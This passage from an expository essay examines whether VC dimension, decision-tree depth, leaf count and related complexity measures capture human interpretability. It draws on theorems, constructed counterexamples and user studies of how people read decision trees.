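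Finite VC dimension therefore plays a technical role in the proof by guaranteeing that a fixed number of trees can represent the whole lottery and that success on a sample carries over to the distribution. Like the bounds on sample size, the proof would hold even if nobody could understand the tests.

*Boosting Simple Learners* (Alon, Gonen and colleagues, 2020) explains why theorists call such classes simple. Textbooks on boosting describe weak rules as "rules of thumb" or as members of an easy-to-learn class, and the paper formalizes this intuition by assuming that the class has bounded VC dimension. The assumption captures how easily a learner can choose among the rules, but a person may still find an individual rule hard to remember.

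A low VC dimension also does not keep the resulting concepts simple. In *Boosting and the Expressive Power of Simple Weak Learners*, da Cunha, Larsen and Zou (2026) study the largest set of points for which a base class can weakly approximate every possible labelling. For a class of VC dimension v and an advantage γ, they prove that the size of this set is at most proportional to v/γ², and that some classes reach this limit. They also examine decision stumps, which compare one measurement with one threshold. The VC dimension of stumps on n measurements grows only as log n, but the size of the set grows roughly as √n/γ, as long as n is small compared with 1/γ². For 64 measurements and weak rules that are right 55% of the time (an advantage of 0.1 in the paper's convention), these formulas give about 6 and 80, ignoring constant factors. A vote of stumps can produce every labelling of such a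 set, even a random one.

### The algebra generated by the base class

Bressan and colleagues also characterize interpretability without mentioning distributions, through the algebra generated by H. This algebra contains all rules that we can build from members of H using "and", "or" and "not" a finite number of times. Every H-based tree expresses such a rule, since each leaf corresponds to a conjunction of answers and the tree outputs yes if the case reaches any leaf labeled yes. Conversely, we can write any finite combination of rules from H as a tree that tests each rule in turn.

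Every concept in the algebra is uniformly H-interpretable, because the tree that expresses it has a fixed depth and no error. The converse is nearly true but needs one addition. Let H contain the rules "x is below a" for all numbers a, and let c be "x is at most 0". No finite combination of rules from H equals c exactly, because c includes 0 but nothing above it. But for any distribution and any ε, a tree of depth 1 can approximate c with error less than ε, because we can choose a above 0 but close enough to it that the cases between 0 and a have a probability of less than ε.

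We can handle such concepts by enlarging H to include its limits, which are rules that agree with some member of H on every finite set of cases. If H has finite VC dimension, the uniformly H-interpretable concepts are exactly the finite combinations of rules from this enlarged class. A disk is not uniformly H-interpretable when H consists of half-planes, because no finite combination of half-planes has a curved edge.

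As this description shows, the third case of the trichotomy is broad. It includes every finite combination of rules, whether it has two rules or a million.

Bressan and colleagues' results also extend to complexity measures other than depth, provided that combining rules adds only a limited amount to their complexity. Leaf count is a natural alternative. A tree of depth κ has at most 2^κ leaves, and a tree with L leaves has a depth of at most L − 1, so a constant limit on one implies a constant limit on the other. The same concepts are therefore interpretable under both measures, even though depth and leaf count can rank two particular trees differently.

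However, the condition only prevents complexity from growing too quickly, and doesn't require it to grow at all. It therefore allows a measure that assigns zero to every rule, under which every approximable concept is interpretable at a constant complexity of zero. This generality is a mathematical strength, because the trichotomy doesn't depend on the details of trees. But it also means that the theorem can't be evidence for depth as a measure of human difficulty, since it would hold equally well for a measure that ignores difficulty.

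### What the depth bound means for a reader

Suppose that, on every distribution, some tree with two levels of questions is right at least 60% of the time, so that d = 2 and γ = 0.1, and that we want an error of at most 1%. The logarithmic bound is then 100 × log(50) questions, which is 391 with natural logarithms, as used in the calculation for the vote, and 564 with base-2 logarithms. At ten seconds per question, a clerk would need about 65 minutes to answer 391 questions and 94 minutes to answer 564, which is too long for the model to count as simulatable in Lipton's sense.

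These are upper bounds, and the best tree may be much shallower. In the example with the numbers 1, 2 and 3, the weak trees have depth 1 and an error of at most 1/3, so γ is 1/6. For an error of 1%, the bound on depth is about 70, although a tree of depth 2 makes no mistakes. The bound is loose even when the weak trees are independently right 60% of the time. By a normal approximation, about 130 two-question trees are then enough, instead of 196, for a depth of about 260. A bound of 391 therefore doesn't show whether a concept is hard or easy to understand, because the theorem only guarantees that some tree is no deeper than that.

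Alon and colleagues show that if the weak rules come from a class of finite VC dimension, the number needed grows roughly as 1/γ instead of 1/γ². If the weak rules are right only 51% of the time, this is roughly the difference between 100 rules and 10,000, again ignoring constants and logarithms. Their method collects weak rules until, for every pair of sample cases with opposite labels, at least one rule gives the two cases different answers. No two cases with opposite labels then share the same list of answers, so the list determines the label. A majority vote can't always achieve this saving, but a decision tree can, because it can check every rule and assign any label to each leaf. Such a tree can be harder to survey than a vote, because it may need a separate label for every combination of answers, while the reader of a vote only has to know the individual rules and count their answers.

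The constant κ in the main trichotomy is even less informative about people. It doesn't grow as ε shrinks, but it can be any finite number. Suppose the inputs are black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, and H contains the 784 tests of the form "is this pixel black?". H has a VC dimension of at most 9 because it contains only 784 rules. A tree that tests every pixel can reproduce any yes/no rule on these images, so every neural network that classifies them is uniformly H-interpretable, with κ at most 784. The same argument applies to any digital input of fixed length if the tests can read its individual bits. The trichotomy separates concepts only when the set of possible cases is infinite, as in the plane. For a network with a fixed number of input bits, the theorem does not determine how small κ is, which is what matters in practice.

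### The human content is in the base class

Suppose H contains a single rule, the neural network we want to understand. Then H has VC dimension 0. A tree of depth 1 can split on the network's output and return that output, so it approximates the network perfectly on every distribution. Both measures are as low as they can be for a rule that isn't constant, even though we have learned nothing about the network.

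Kearns and Mansour point out the same trivial case in boosting. If the class of tests contains the target, the Weak Hypothesis Assumption holds with the largest possible advantage, 1/2. This is harmless for them because they want accurate predictions, but it matters more if we use the theorem to support a claim about comprehension.

Someone has to judge which features are simple by some standard other than VC dimension. One could fairly defend the theorem by saying that nobody would choose a single network as the base class H, and that Bressan and colleagues have simple features in mind, but this defence depends on that judgement. The formal definitions count a base class as simple if its VC dimension is finite, and the single network meets that condition. Requiring H to contain many rules would exclude the single network, but H could then consist of the network and a thousand thresholds.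 Limiting the computation that each test takes would exclude large networks but still allow short calculations on features that mean nothing to the reader.

The choice of H can also make an easy concept look hard. Most people know what a circle is, yet the disk is not H-interpretable when the tests are half-planes. If we add the test "is the point within distance 1 of the centre?", depth 1 is enough. The negative result also depends on requiring accuracy on every distribution. If the points are spread evenly over a square of side 4 centred on the disk, the octagon misclassifies only about 1.1% of them. For that distribution alone, a tree of depth 8 is a reasonable approximation, although the concept falls in the second case of the trichotomy.

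The theorem is most useful to someone who has already found tests her readers understand. If she can show that the concept lies outside the algebra that these tests and their limits generate, no tree of any fixed depth will be accurate on all distributions. She then needs different tests or a narrower range of cases. If the concept is in the algebra, she still needs to find out how deep the tree must be and whether her readers can work with it.

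### Finding the tree

Bressan and colleagues study whether shallow trees exist, not how to find them or how much data that takes. Their proof assumes that whoever builds the tree knows the concept and the distribution, and can search through all trees with unlimited computation.

Finding an optimal tree is NP-complete, so exact search is feasible only when there are not too many features (Schwartz, Berton and van Erven, 2026, *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*). Common programs such as CART and C4.5 instead grow a tree from the root and, at each step, choose the test that most improves a splitting criterion. Kearns and Mansour proved that this procedure is a form of boosting. Under the Weak Hypothesis Assumption, it eventually reduces the error below any desired level ε. The size of the tree depends on the splitting criterion. With the best criterion they found, a tree of size (1/ε)^(C/γ²)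 is enough, for some constant C.

They also proved that trees are sometimes a poor way to combine weak rules. One example is the concept "more than half of the n features are present", with single features as tests. A majority vote of the n features expresses this concept directly. But if all combinations of features are equally likely, every tree with an error below 1/4 has a size exponential in n and a depth that grows at least in proportion to n. A better search algorithm therefore could not find a small tree with that accuracy.

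Schwartz and colleagues avoid some of these large trees by letting a leaf pass the case to a black-box model. They tested this on CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs, with a system that detects features people can name and then classifies the bird from them. A tree of depth 8 that passed on the harder photographs was as accurate as a system whose final stage was a neural network with 60,000 parameters. The tree classified 57% of the photographs itself. For the other 43%, a reader can see why the tree passed the photograph on, but not why the black box classified it as it did. The trichotomy concerns trees that approximate the black box everywhere, which this method does not require.

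### Constant depth for infinite VC dimension

Bressan and colleagues left open whether the logarithmic bound for base classes of infinite VC dimension can be improved to a constant. No later paper appears to have settled this directly. Schwartz and colleagues cite the theory in a single sentence, as a characterization of when trees can approximate a black box. Kearns and Mansour reported a related lower bound in 1996, based on a construction by Yoav Freund. For some concepts, trees need size at least (1/ε)^(c/γ²) for some constant c, so their depth must grow with log(1/ε). But ruling out constant depth requires a single concept and a single base class for which the depth keeps growing as ε shrinks.

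An example from polling suggests that such a pair exists. Each case is a complete record of a vote in a town of any size, where at least 60% of the voters were on the winning side. The concept is "yes won". A test in H specifies one voter for each town size and returns that voter's vote. On any distribution, a randomly chosen voter agrees with the result at least 60% of the time, so some test has an error of at most 40%. The logarithmic bound then applies with d = 1 and γ = 0.1 and gives a depth of about 196 for an error of 1%.

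To see that no constant depth is enough, suppose "yes" got 60% of the vote in half of the cases and 40% in the other half, the voters are in random order, and the towns are very large. In any tree of depth k, a town where "yes" lost has a probability of at least about 0.4^k of reaching the end of the branch on which every answer is yes, and a town where "yes" won is even more likely to reach it. Both get the same verdict there, so the tree's error is at least about half of 0.4^k. This is above zero for any fixed k, so we can choose an ε below it. For example, a tree of depth 4 has an error of at least about 1.3%, so an error of 1% takes at least five questions.

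This H has infinite VC dimension. For any m, a large enough town has m possible records such that every yes/no labelling of them matches some voter's choices. If all towns had the same number of voters, H would be finite and a tree with a question for every voter would have constant depth, as the trichotomy requires. The polling example also shows how little the distinction between constant and logarithmic depth may matter to a reader. In a town of a million voters, the constant-depth tree that never errs could take hundreds of thousands of questions, while a poll of about 200 voters is enough for an error of 1%.

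## Mathematical cases where the measures and simplicity disagree

Neither VC dimension nor tree depth consistently gives low scores to rules that are easy to state and high scores to rules that are hard to state, as a measure of simplicity would. A critic could dismiss some of the counterexamples as artificial, but others occur in ordinary trees grown from data.

### One parameter and infinite VC dimension

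Suppose the cases are numbers and H contains every rule of the form "yes if sin(ωx) is positive". Each rule gives a yes wherever a regular wave along the number line is above zero, and its only parameter, ω, sets how tightly the waves are packed. This family has infinite VC dimension, whereas thresholds, which also have one parameter, have a VC dimension of 1.

To label the points 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 as yes, no and yes, we start with 1, add 100 because the point 1/100 should get a no, and multiply by π, which gives ω = 101π. The products ωx are then 10.1π, 1.01π and 0.101π. The sine is positive between 0 and π, negative between π and 2π, and repeats every 2π. Since 10.1π is equivalent to 0.1π, the sines are positive, negative and positive, which gives the labels yes, no and yes.

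The recipe works for any number of points 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on. Each point 10^(−i) that should get a no adds 10^i to the starting 1. At the point 10^(−j), powers larger than 10^j add even multiples of π, which don't change the sign. If the label should be no, the power 10^j adds exactly π, which flips the sign. The remaining terms add up to less than 0.12π, too little to change the sign. The family therefore shatters sets of every size.

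The infinite VC dimension belongs to the whole family of rules. It arguably suits the rules in which ω encodes the labels of many points. To label 100 points, ω/π may need 101 digits, and nobody could apply that rule by eye. But the family also includes the rule with ω = 2, which anyone can draw. If we allow only whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 for ω, the VC dimension falls to at most 9, though the rule with ω = 2 is exactly as easy to draw as before.

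A class of unreadable rules can also have a low VC dimension. Suppose eight rules are each made by tossing a coin for every one of the 1,048,576 cases that twenty yes/no features allow. These rules form a class of VC dimension at most 3, but writing one of them down will almost certainly take about a million yes/no entries. Conjunctions over the same features, such as "young and employed", are readable, but their class has a VC dimension of at least 20. If 20 cases each lack exactly one feature, a different one each time, conjunctions can label them in every possible way, because a conjunction is false for the cases that lack a feature it requires and true for the rest. The neural network that served as its own base class in the previous section was a more extreme example of the same problem.

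### Short rules with deep trees

Suppose a loan applicant has to hand in five documents. The rule "approve if all five are present" needs a decision tree of depth 5. If the path for a complete application skipped a document, an applicant who lacked only that document would also be approved. The path therefore has five tests. The other branch of each test ends in a refusal, so the tree has six leaves, five for refusal and one for approval.

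Like the previous rule, the rule "an odd number are there" takes one short sentence to state but needs depth 5. Adding or removing any one document reverses the verdict, so every path has to test all five. The tree has 32 leaves, the most that a tree without repeated tests can have on five yes/no features.

Most other rules on five features also need depth 5. A leaf at depth 4 or less leaves at least one feature untested, so it covers an even number of the 32 possible applications. If all the leaves are that shallow, the tree accepts an even number of applications. Half of the 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) rules on five features accept an odd number, so they all need depth 5. "All five are there" is one of them, because it accepts exactly one application. It therefore has the same depth as more than two billion other rules, most of which have no description much shorter than a list of 32 verdicts.

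Leaf count separates the two document rules, but it ranks "an odd number" as high as any rule on five features can go. A clerk could apply that rule with much less than a 32-leaf tree. She could go through the documents one at a time and remember only whether the count so far is odd or even. A diagram whose branches can rejoin expresses this procedure with nine tests, whereas the tree has 31. (Discovering the rule from examples is a different task, and may be much harder than applying it.)

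Other rules have a low depth despite having many features. One example is an alarm panel in a building with eight rooms. Three switches set a room number, and a lamp lights up if the smoke detector in that room is on. Engineers call this a multiplexer. Its rule has 11 features, but a tree of depth 4 is enough, because three tests identify the room and a fourth checks its detector. A tree of depth 3 is too small, because it has at most seven tests and the lamp can depend on any of the 11 features. Measured by depth, the alarm panel's rule is simpler than "all five documents are there", although it takes more words to explain and has more than twice as many features.

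A program that grows trees one test at a time could miss this shallow tree, so the depth of the tree it produces may depend more on the program than on the rule. If all settings are equally likely, knowing one switch leaves the chance that the lamp is on at 1/2, but knowing that a given detector is on raises it to 9/16. A program that chooses the most informative single test will therefore start with a detector. When that detector is on, the lamp still depends on the other ten features, and testing them takes at least four more levels, so the tree has a depth of at least 5.

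### Depth depends on the features

Suppose a bank lends to two partners if their incomes x and y add up to at least 1, where each income is between 0 and 1 in units of 100,000. If each test in a decision tree can compare only one income with a cut-off, the region where the tree's output is yes is a finite set of rectangles. The boundary of the bank's rule is a diagonal line, which no finite set of rectangles can match.

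Suppose the incomes are spread evenly over the square. If a leaf's rectangle contains a stretch of the diagonal that is s wide, it also contains the s-by-s square around that stretch. Half of this square should get a yes and half a no, so the leaf is wrong on an area of at least s²/2. The widths of the stretches add up to 1, so with L leaves the total error is smallest when every stretch is 1/L wide, and it is then at least 1/(2L). A tree of depth 5 has at most 32 leaves, so its error is at least 1/64, or about 1.6%. A staircase reaches this limit. Four levels of cuts divide the square into 16 equal columns, and a fifth divides each column at the height where the diagonal crosses its middle. Each further level halves the smallest possible error, so getting below 1% takes depth 6, and getting below 0.1% takes depth 9.

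If the bank adds household income to its list of features, a single test is enough and makes no mistakes. But if the tree could test only the sum and the difference of the two incomes, the rule "the first partner earns at least 50,000" would need ever deeper trees. As with the disk in the previous section, the required depth depends on the available tests as much as on the rule.

*A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks* (Kumar, 2026) uses the geometric simplicity of decision boundaries as a notion of interpretability and gets a very different ranking. Its measure, Radon total variation, applies to a numerical score and was developed for networks with one hidden layer. In one dimension, it adds up the changes in the score's slope. A ramp that rises from 0 to 1 over a width w has slope 1/w, so its slope changes by 1/w at the bottom and again at the top, for a total of 2/w. This is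 20 for a width of 0.1 and 200 for a width of 0.01, and it grows without limit as the ramp becomes a vertical step. Kumar proves that trees with hard cut-offs have infinite complexity by this measure in any number of dimensions, so a tree of depth 1 gets the same value as a tree of depth 20. If each cut-off is replaced with a smooth S-shaped curve, the complexity is still infinite from depth 2 onwards.

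This gap concerns the score, not the yes-or-no answer obtained by comparing it with a cut-off. Kumar constructs a smooth score of finite complexity that reproduces a box exactly once the cut-off is applied. The gap matters to someone who wants a network's score to be both geometrically simple and close to the tree's output, but it is not evidence that people find a single cut-off hard to understand.

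### When a path overstates the reason

People often explain a tree's decision by reading out the path that led to it. Suppose a tree accepts an application only if all five documents are there, and checks them in order. If an applicant lacks only the fifth, her path has five tests, but the missing document alone is enough to explain the refusal.

No ordering of the tests avoids this. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva prove it in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022) for the mirror-image rule, "at least one feature is true". Every tree that classifies all cases correctly has a path that tests all m features, even though the last result alone determines the answer, so the path is m times as long as the explanation needs to be.

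They found the same problem in published trees. One example, produced by a program that searches for optimal sparse trees, classifies tic-tac-toe boards. One of its paths checks that the centre, top left and bottom left squares have no x and that the top right and bottom right do. The two squares with an x are enough to determine the verdict. Of the three paths that end in the opposite verdict, one requires the bottom right to have no x, and the other two require the top right to have no x. A board with an x in both squares therefore can't reach the opposite verdict, whatever is in the other three.

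Izza and colleagues also grew trees from public datasets with a commercial program, Interpretable AI, limiting the depth to 6. Among the trees that reached this depth, the share of paths with redundant features ranged from 0% for a dataset of handwritten digits to 86% for one of car evaluations. In the car tree, an average of 45% of the features on such paths were unnecessary. A path in the digits tree is therefore a much better explanation than one in the car tree, although the two trees have the same depth.

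They conclude that trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means having succinct explanations. However, their algorithms removed the redundancy from each of the Interpretable AI trees in at most 0.4 seconds, so a bank could keep its tree and send applicants the shortened reasons. The redundant tests are still useful for finding the verdict, since a clerk who doesn't know which document is missing has to check the documents in some order. Depth measures that work, so it includes these tests, but they don't belong in the justification.

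Explanation size, another alternative to depth, counts the different attributes on a path instead of the tests. "Age at least 18" and "age under 65" are two tests but one attribute. Counting attributes seems closer to what an applicant has to take in, but it can also favour absurd trees. Suppose a bank has 1,024 customers and lends to those who are employed and free of debt, who by coincidence are exactly those with odd account numbers. A tree that tests employment and debt has depth 2 and a largest explanation size of 2. A tree that only compares account numbers with cut-offs needs depth 10, because the verdict changes at every number, but its explanation size is 1, so it counts as the simpler tree by that measure.

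Depth and explanation size don't have to conflict very much. For any list of n cases that trees can classify without error, some tree has the smallest possible explanation size in the worst case and a depth of at most

2 × (the smallest possible depth) + log₂ n.

It is built from a tree whose questions ask for the exact value of an attribute, so no path needs to ask about the same attribute twice. Each question is replaced with a series of cut-offs, with the values that many cases share near the top. A value that applies to a fraction p of the remaining cases takes at most log₂(1/p) + 2 cut-offs. Along any path, the logarithms add up to at most log₂ n, and the 2s add up to twice the number of attributes, which can't exceed the smallest possible depth. For the 1,024 customers, the limit is 14.

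### Many trees for one rule

A tree also puts its tests in an order, which the rule may not require. "All five documents are there" has 120 trees of depth 5 with six leaves, one for each order of the documents. If an applicant lacks documents 1 and 4, half of these trees refuse her at document 1 and the other half at document 4. All 120 have the same depth and leaf count, so the bank can't use either number to choose among them. "An odd number are there" has 1,658,880 trees without repeated tests, because the order can differ from branch to branch.

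McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, call two trees predictively equivalent if they express the same rule. They point out that the order of the tests matters when information is missing. Suppose a tree for "A and B" tests A first. If A is unknown and B is false, a reader gets stuck at the root, even though the answer must be no. The order also affects some standard measures of a feature's importance, so whether A or B looks more important can depend on which equivalent tree is used.

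To find out how common this is, McTavish and colleagues collected all the trees that scored nearly as well as the best one, where the score counts a tree's mistakes and adds a penalty for each leaf. The COMPAS dataset, which records whether 6,907 people were arrested within two years of leaving prison, gave about 12,785 near-optimal trees but only about 2,135 different rules. A dataset on whether people would accept a coupon gave about 666 trees and 55 rules. Someone who counts how many good trees use a feature may therefore be counting the same rule many times.

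Their solution is to rewrite each tree as a shortest list of sufficient conditions, which has no order of tests. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025), in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, object that this rewriting can take exponential time for some trees. They also warn that it could give equivalent trees different lists if the program doesn't run exactly the same way each time. They prove that polynomial-time algorithms can do the same jobs. An algorithm can test equivalence by comparing every path in one tree with every path in the other. The trees differ only if some case could follow a path in each tree and get opposite verdicts. For two trees with 32 leaves each, this takes at most 1,024 comparisons. The dispute is about how to compute equivalence, so it doesn't undermine the point that a drawing of a tree contains choices that are not part of its rule.

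### Measuring how hard it is to answer questions

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) proposes measuring interpretability by how hard it is for a computer to answer questions people might ask about a model's decision, instead of by counting tests or leaves. For a given question, one class of models is more interpretable than another if answering the question for the first class falls in an easier complexity class.

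The comparison covers three types of model that take yes/no features as input. The first is a tree-like diagram, which can be an ordinary decision tree or have branches that rejoin. The second is a linear model, which compares a weighted sum of the features with a cut-off. The third is a neural network with several layers.

| Question | Tree-like diagrams | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
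| Can changing at most k features reverse the verdict? | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Are some k or fewer of the features enough for the verdict? | NP-complete | polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Are these particular features enough? | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| How many cases with these feature values get a yes? | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

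"Polynomial time" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. Most computer scientists believe that none of the other problems in the table can be solved this quickly, and that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones.

The table supports the common view that trees are easier to explain than neural networks, but it doesn't show that either trees or linear models are easier to explain overall. Counting the cases that get a yes is easy for a tree. With n yes/no features, a leaf reached after k different tests covers 2^(n−k) cases, so we only need to add up the leaves labelled yes. For a linear model, we have to count the combinations of weights that reach a total, which is a version of the hard knapsack problem. Finding the smallest sufficient reason, however, is easy for a linear model but hard for a tree. In a linear model, we can rank the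 features by how strongly they support the verdict and take them from the top until the rest can't overturn it. A tree has no such ranking, because one feature may matter only when another has a certain value. The fast algorithms that Izza and colleagues use avoid this difficulty because they only look for a reason from which nothing can be dropped, even though a different reason might be shorter.

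Barceló and colleagues also found some support for the idea that depth matters in neural networks. Under a standard assumption about complexity classes, and with limits on the size of the weights, they prove that finding the smallest change to an input that reverses the verdict is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6. But depth here means the number of layers of calculation, rather than the number of questions a reader has to follow.

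The approach usefully starts with questions people have, such as what change would reverse a decision. However, it measures how a computer's worst-case time grows with the size of the model. It grades all trees the same, so it can't help a bank choose between a tree with eight leaves and one with 800. For the smaller tree, a computer can answer even the NP-complete question almost instantly. Replacing every feature name with a code would also leave the table unchanged.

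Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that most definitions of interpretability refer to people, and they don't claim theirs is the right one. They note that the ranking depends on which questions one picks, and that they studied only explanations of individual predictions. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) extends the approach to questions about a whole model, and *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) applies it to models that combine several others.

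### What the measures still get right

Most of these examples change the features, the class of rules or the kind of model. In practice, people often use depth to compare trees built from the same features, and depth is more reliable for those comparisons.

Suppose a bank and its clerks have agreed on 20 yes/no questions that everyone understands. There are at most 328 billion trees of depth 3 over these questions, so 39 yes/no entries are enough to specify one, compared with more than a million for an arbitrary rule. A shallow tree over agreed features is therefore always short to write down. But some short rules, such as "an odd number are there" and "together they earn at least 100,000", have no small tree, so high depth is only weak evidence that a rule has no short statement.

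The VC dimension provides no such guarantee for a single rule, as the eight coin-toss rules show. But it can't decrease when a class grows, so raising the depth limit never lowers it, and the two measures never disagree about which of two classes of depth-limited trees is richer. With the 20 questions, the lower and upper bounds on the VC dimension rise from 8 and 38 at depth 3 to 32 and 165 at depth 5.

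Even here, small differences in depth are less informative. A tree of depth 5 can have anywhere from 6 to 32 leaves, and the trees that Izza and colleagues grew to depth 6 varied widely in how many paths had redundant features. Anyone comparing trees of similar depth should therefore also count the leaves and check the paths for redundancy, which a computer can do quickly. If every accurate tree is deep, the bank should first ask its clerks whether the list of questions is missing a familiar quantity, such as a total or a count.

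## Experiments in which people read and use models

Researchers can test depth and leaf count as proxies for comprehension by giving people different trees and measuring how well people use them. They can't test VC dimension this way, because it is a property of a whole class of rules and a reader sees only one rule at a time. Leaf count is the closest substitute, since a higher limit on leaves allows a richer class.

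### A survey with eleven trees

In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) surveyed 69 people about 11 decision trees that sort animals into seven classes, such as mammals, birds and insects. The trees test attributes such as feathers, fins or the number of legs. They have 3 to 11 leaves, a depth of 2 to 7, and a branching factor (the number of branches at each test) of 2 to 4. The researchers chose animals so that everyone would know the subject.

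The survey had 98 questions. Four of its six tasks measured performance:

| Task | What the respondent did | Questions | Mean time | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Used the tree to find an animal's class | 30 | 17.8 s | 97.6% |
| Explain | Said which attributes would have to change, stay the same or not matter for the animal to land in another class | 18 | 27.3 s | 87.7% |
| Validate | Checked whether the tree agrees with a statement about a class | 23 | 15.9 s | 96.0% |
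| Discover | Found the property that makes a few members of a class unusual, such as being a flightless bird | 8 | 25.9 s | 72.8% |

In the other two tasks, respondents rated how comprehensible each of the 11 trees was and compared eight pairs of trees. All 69 people did the classify task, but only 52 did the rest: 26 students, 19 data-mining experts and 7 other IT specialists.

Everyone who did a task answered all its questions, so the researchers could compare the same person's answers on different trees. This matters in a small sample because some people are much faster than others. The question order varied between respondents so that practice would not favour any particular tree.

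### Leaf count predicted the ratings better than depth

Respondents rated each tree on a five-point scale from very easy to very difficult to understand. The average ratings correlated 0.97 with the number of leaves, 0.88 with the number of nodes, 0.57 with depth and 0.17 with the branching factor.

Much of the 0.57 for depth may be due to leaf count. Trees with more leaves tend to be deeper, and Piltaver and colleagues saw no consistent effect of depth on the ratings among trees with the same number of leaves. They also asked people to compare two trees that each had nine leaves and three branches per test, one of depth 2 and the other of depth 4. On a scale from −3 to 3, where 0 means equally comprehensible, the average answer was 0.15. About 35% of people saw no difference, and only 29% saw more than a slight one. About half of that 29% preferred the deeper tree.

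We can work out the shapes of these two trees, since a tree with three branches at every test and nine leaves must have exactly four tests. The shallow tree has one test at the root and one below each branch, so every animal needs two tests. The deep tree must be a chain. At each test before the last, two branches end in leaves and the third leads to the next test, so an animal needs between one and four tests. A reader could reasonably prefer either tree, depending on whether she cares more about the easy cases or the hard ones.

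This comparison uses only one pair of trees and relies on people's opinions of them. The correlations also come from only 11 trees. If these were a random sample, which they were not, the 95% confidence intervals would run from about 0.89 to 0.99 for leaf count and from about −0.05 to 0.87 for depth. The survey is therefore good evidence that leaf count correlates with people's ratings of small trees, but the effect of depth remains very uncertain. No tree's average rating reached "difficult to comprehend", and Piltaver and colleagues warn against extending the results to larger trees.

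They did not analyse tree depth in the four performance tasks. Few pairs of their trees differed only in depth, and they expected the effects of the other properties to mask depth's small effect.

### The depth of the question

The results are clearer for question depth, which is the depth of the deepest leaf a reader must reach to answer a particular question. In the papaya tree, a question about an orange fruit has depth 1 because the colour alone determines the answer, while a question about a fruit of the right colour has depth 2. A tree of depth 7 can also have questions of depth 1.

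For the classify task, the researchers compared questions that differed by one step in question depth but had the same leaf count and branching factor. Respondents took significantly longer on the deeper question in 13 of 18 tests and rated it significantly harder in 16 of 18. Question depth had no effect on accuracy, probably because almost everyone answered correctly. In the other three performance tasks, accuracy tended to fall as question depth rose, but the decline was not statistically significant.

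More leaves also made people slower, but only when the question was not trivial. The effect of leaf count came closer to that of question depth in the validate and discover tasks, where people have to read more of the tree. In the explain task, respondents had to click once per level, so clicking accounted for part of the extra time on deeper questions. The classify task needed only one click per question, which makes its result easier to interpret.

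A tree's depth is the largest question depth possible when classifying a case. The survey therefore supports using tree depth to limit the time for the slowest case, even though people hardly considered depth when they rated whole trees. The results also fit Lipton's distinction between following one path through a tree and examining the whole tree.

Piltaver and colleagues proposed two measures that combine these kinds of work. The first is the sum of the depths of all the leaves. This sum is 65 for the ten-question checklist discussed earlier, which can end after any question, and 64 for a complete tree of depth 4 with yes/no tests. The sums are almost equal, although the checklist is more than twice as deep.

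The measure can also give each leaf a weight. If we weight the leaves by their share of cases, the sum becomes the average number of questions per case, which can be much lower for the checklist than for the complete tree. A bank whose clerks have to explain refusals to customers could instead give refusals more weight.

The second measure adds up the branching factors along each path, because a test with more branches gives the reader more options to look at. Without weights, the first measure had a correlation of 0.74 with the ratings and the second 0.90. Weighting by the number of cases raised the second to 0.94. Neither measure did better than leaf count, and all these figures come from the same 11 trees. Stronger evidence would come from new trees on which the measures differ.

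### Names, drawings and experience

Respondents also compared pairs of trees that differed in how they were drawn or labelled. Piltaver and colleagues used the drawing style of the program Orange for most of the survey and compared it with plain text and the style of another program, Weka.

| What differed | Version that people preferred | Average preference, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing or indented text | Orange drawing | 2.31 |
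| 4 or 10 leaves | 4 leaves | 1.92 |
| Meaningful or meaningless names | Meaningful names | 1.54 |
| Orange or Weka drawing | Orange drawing | 1.1 |
| Ordered or random layout | Shallow branches on the left | 0.56 |
| Depth 2 or 4, with nine leaves | No clear preference | 0.15 |

None of the complexity measures depends on names, yet people cared about names nearly as much as about having 4 leaves instead of 10. The researchers did not time anyone using the tree with meaningless names, so the result doesn't show whether people would classify animals more slowly with it. People may dislike such a tree mainly because they can't connect it with anything they know. Respondents may have preferred Orange's drawings partly because they had already used them in the earlier tasks.

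People took longer and made more mistakes when they checked a negated statement against a tree than when they checked a positive one. This effect was larger than those of question depth, leaf count and branching factor.

Experience also affected accuracy. Experts answered 96% of questions correctly in the explain task and 89% in the discover task, compared with 83% and 64% for students. The two groups did equally well in the validate task. The same tree can therefore be harder for one group than for another, and the size of the gap depends on the task. All the students had taken at least an introductory course in data mining, so the survey provides little evidence about people who have never seen a decision tree.

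The choice of animals has a similar drawback. The familiar vocabulary didn't obscure the effects of tree shape, but bank clerks or patients may have to read trees about things they don't know. Respondents might also have answered some questions from their knowledge of animals instead of reading the tree.

### Trees compared with rules, tables and networks

Other researchers have compared different kinds of model and treated size as a secondary question. According to Piltaver and colleagues, the 2011 study by Allahyari and Lavesson was probably the first experiment on the comprehensibility of classification models. Fifty students compared pairs of models produced by three tree-learning and three rule-learning programs. They found trees easier to understand than rules and tended to find more complex models harder to understand. The study recorded only opinions, so it could not show whether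 the students used the preferred models more successfully.

Also in 2011, Huysmans and co-authors asked business students to use decision tables, trees and rules to classify a case, check a statement and decide whether two models were equivalent. They measured the students' speed, accuracy and confidence. According to a summary by Piltaver and colleagues, the results favoured tables in which every case matches exactly one entry. Such a table has no depth in the sense used for trees, although we could rewrite it as a tree. The study therefore suggests that changing the format can help readers even when the rule is not simplified. It included only students with no experience of these formats, and only cases with two possible classes.

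*Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (Silva, Killian and colleagues, 2020) reports a small study in which fifteen people saw three controllers for a cart that has to keep a pole balanced: a decision tree, a list of if-then rules and a simplified neural network. They predicted each controller's decisions in five situations. They were significantly faster with the tree and the list than with the network, and rated both as more interpretable and usable.

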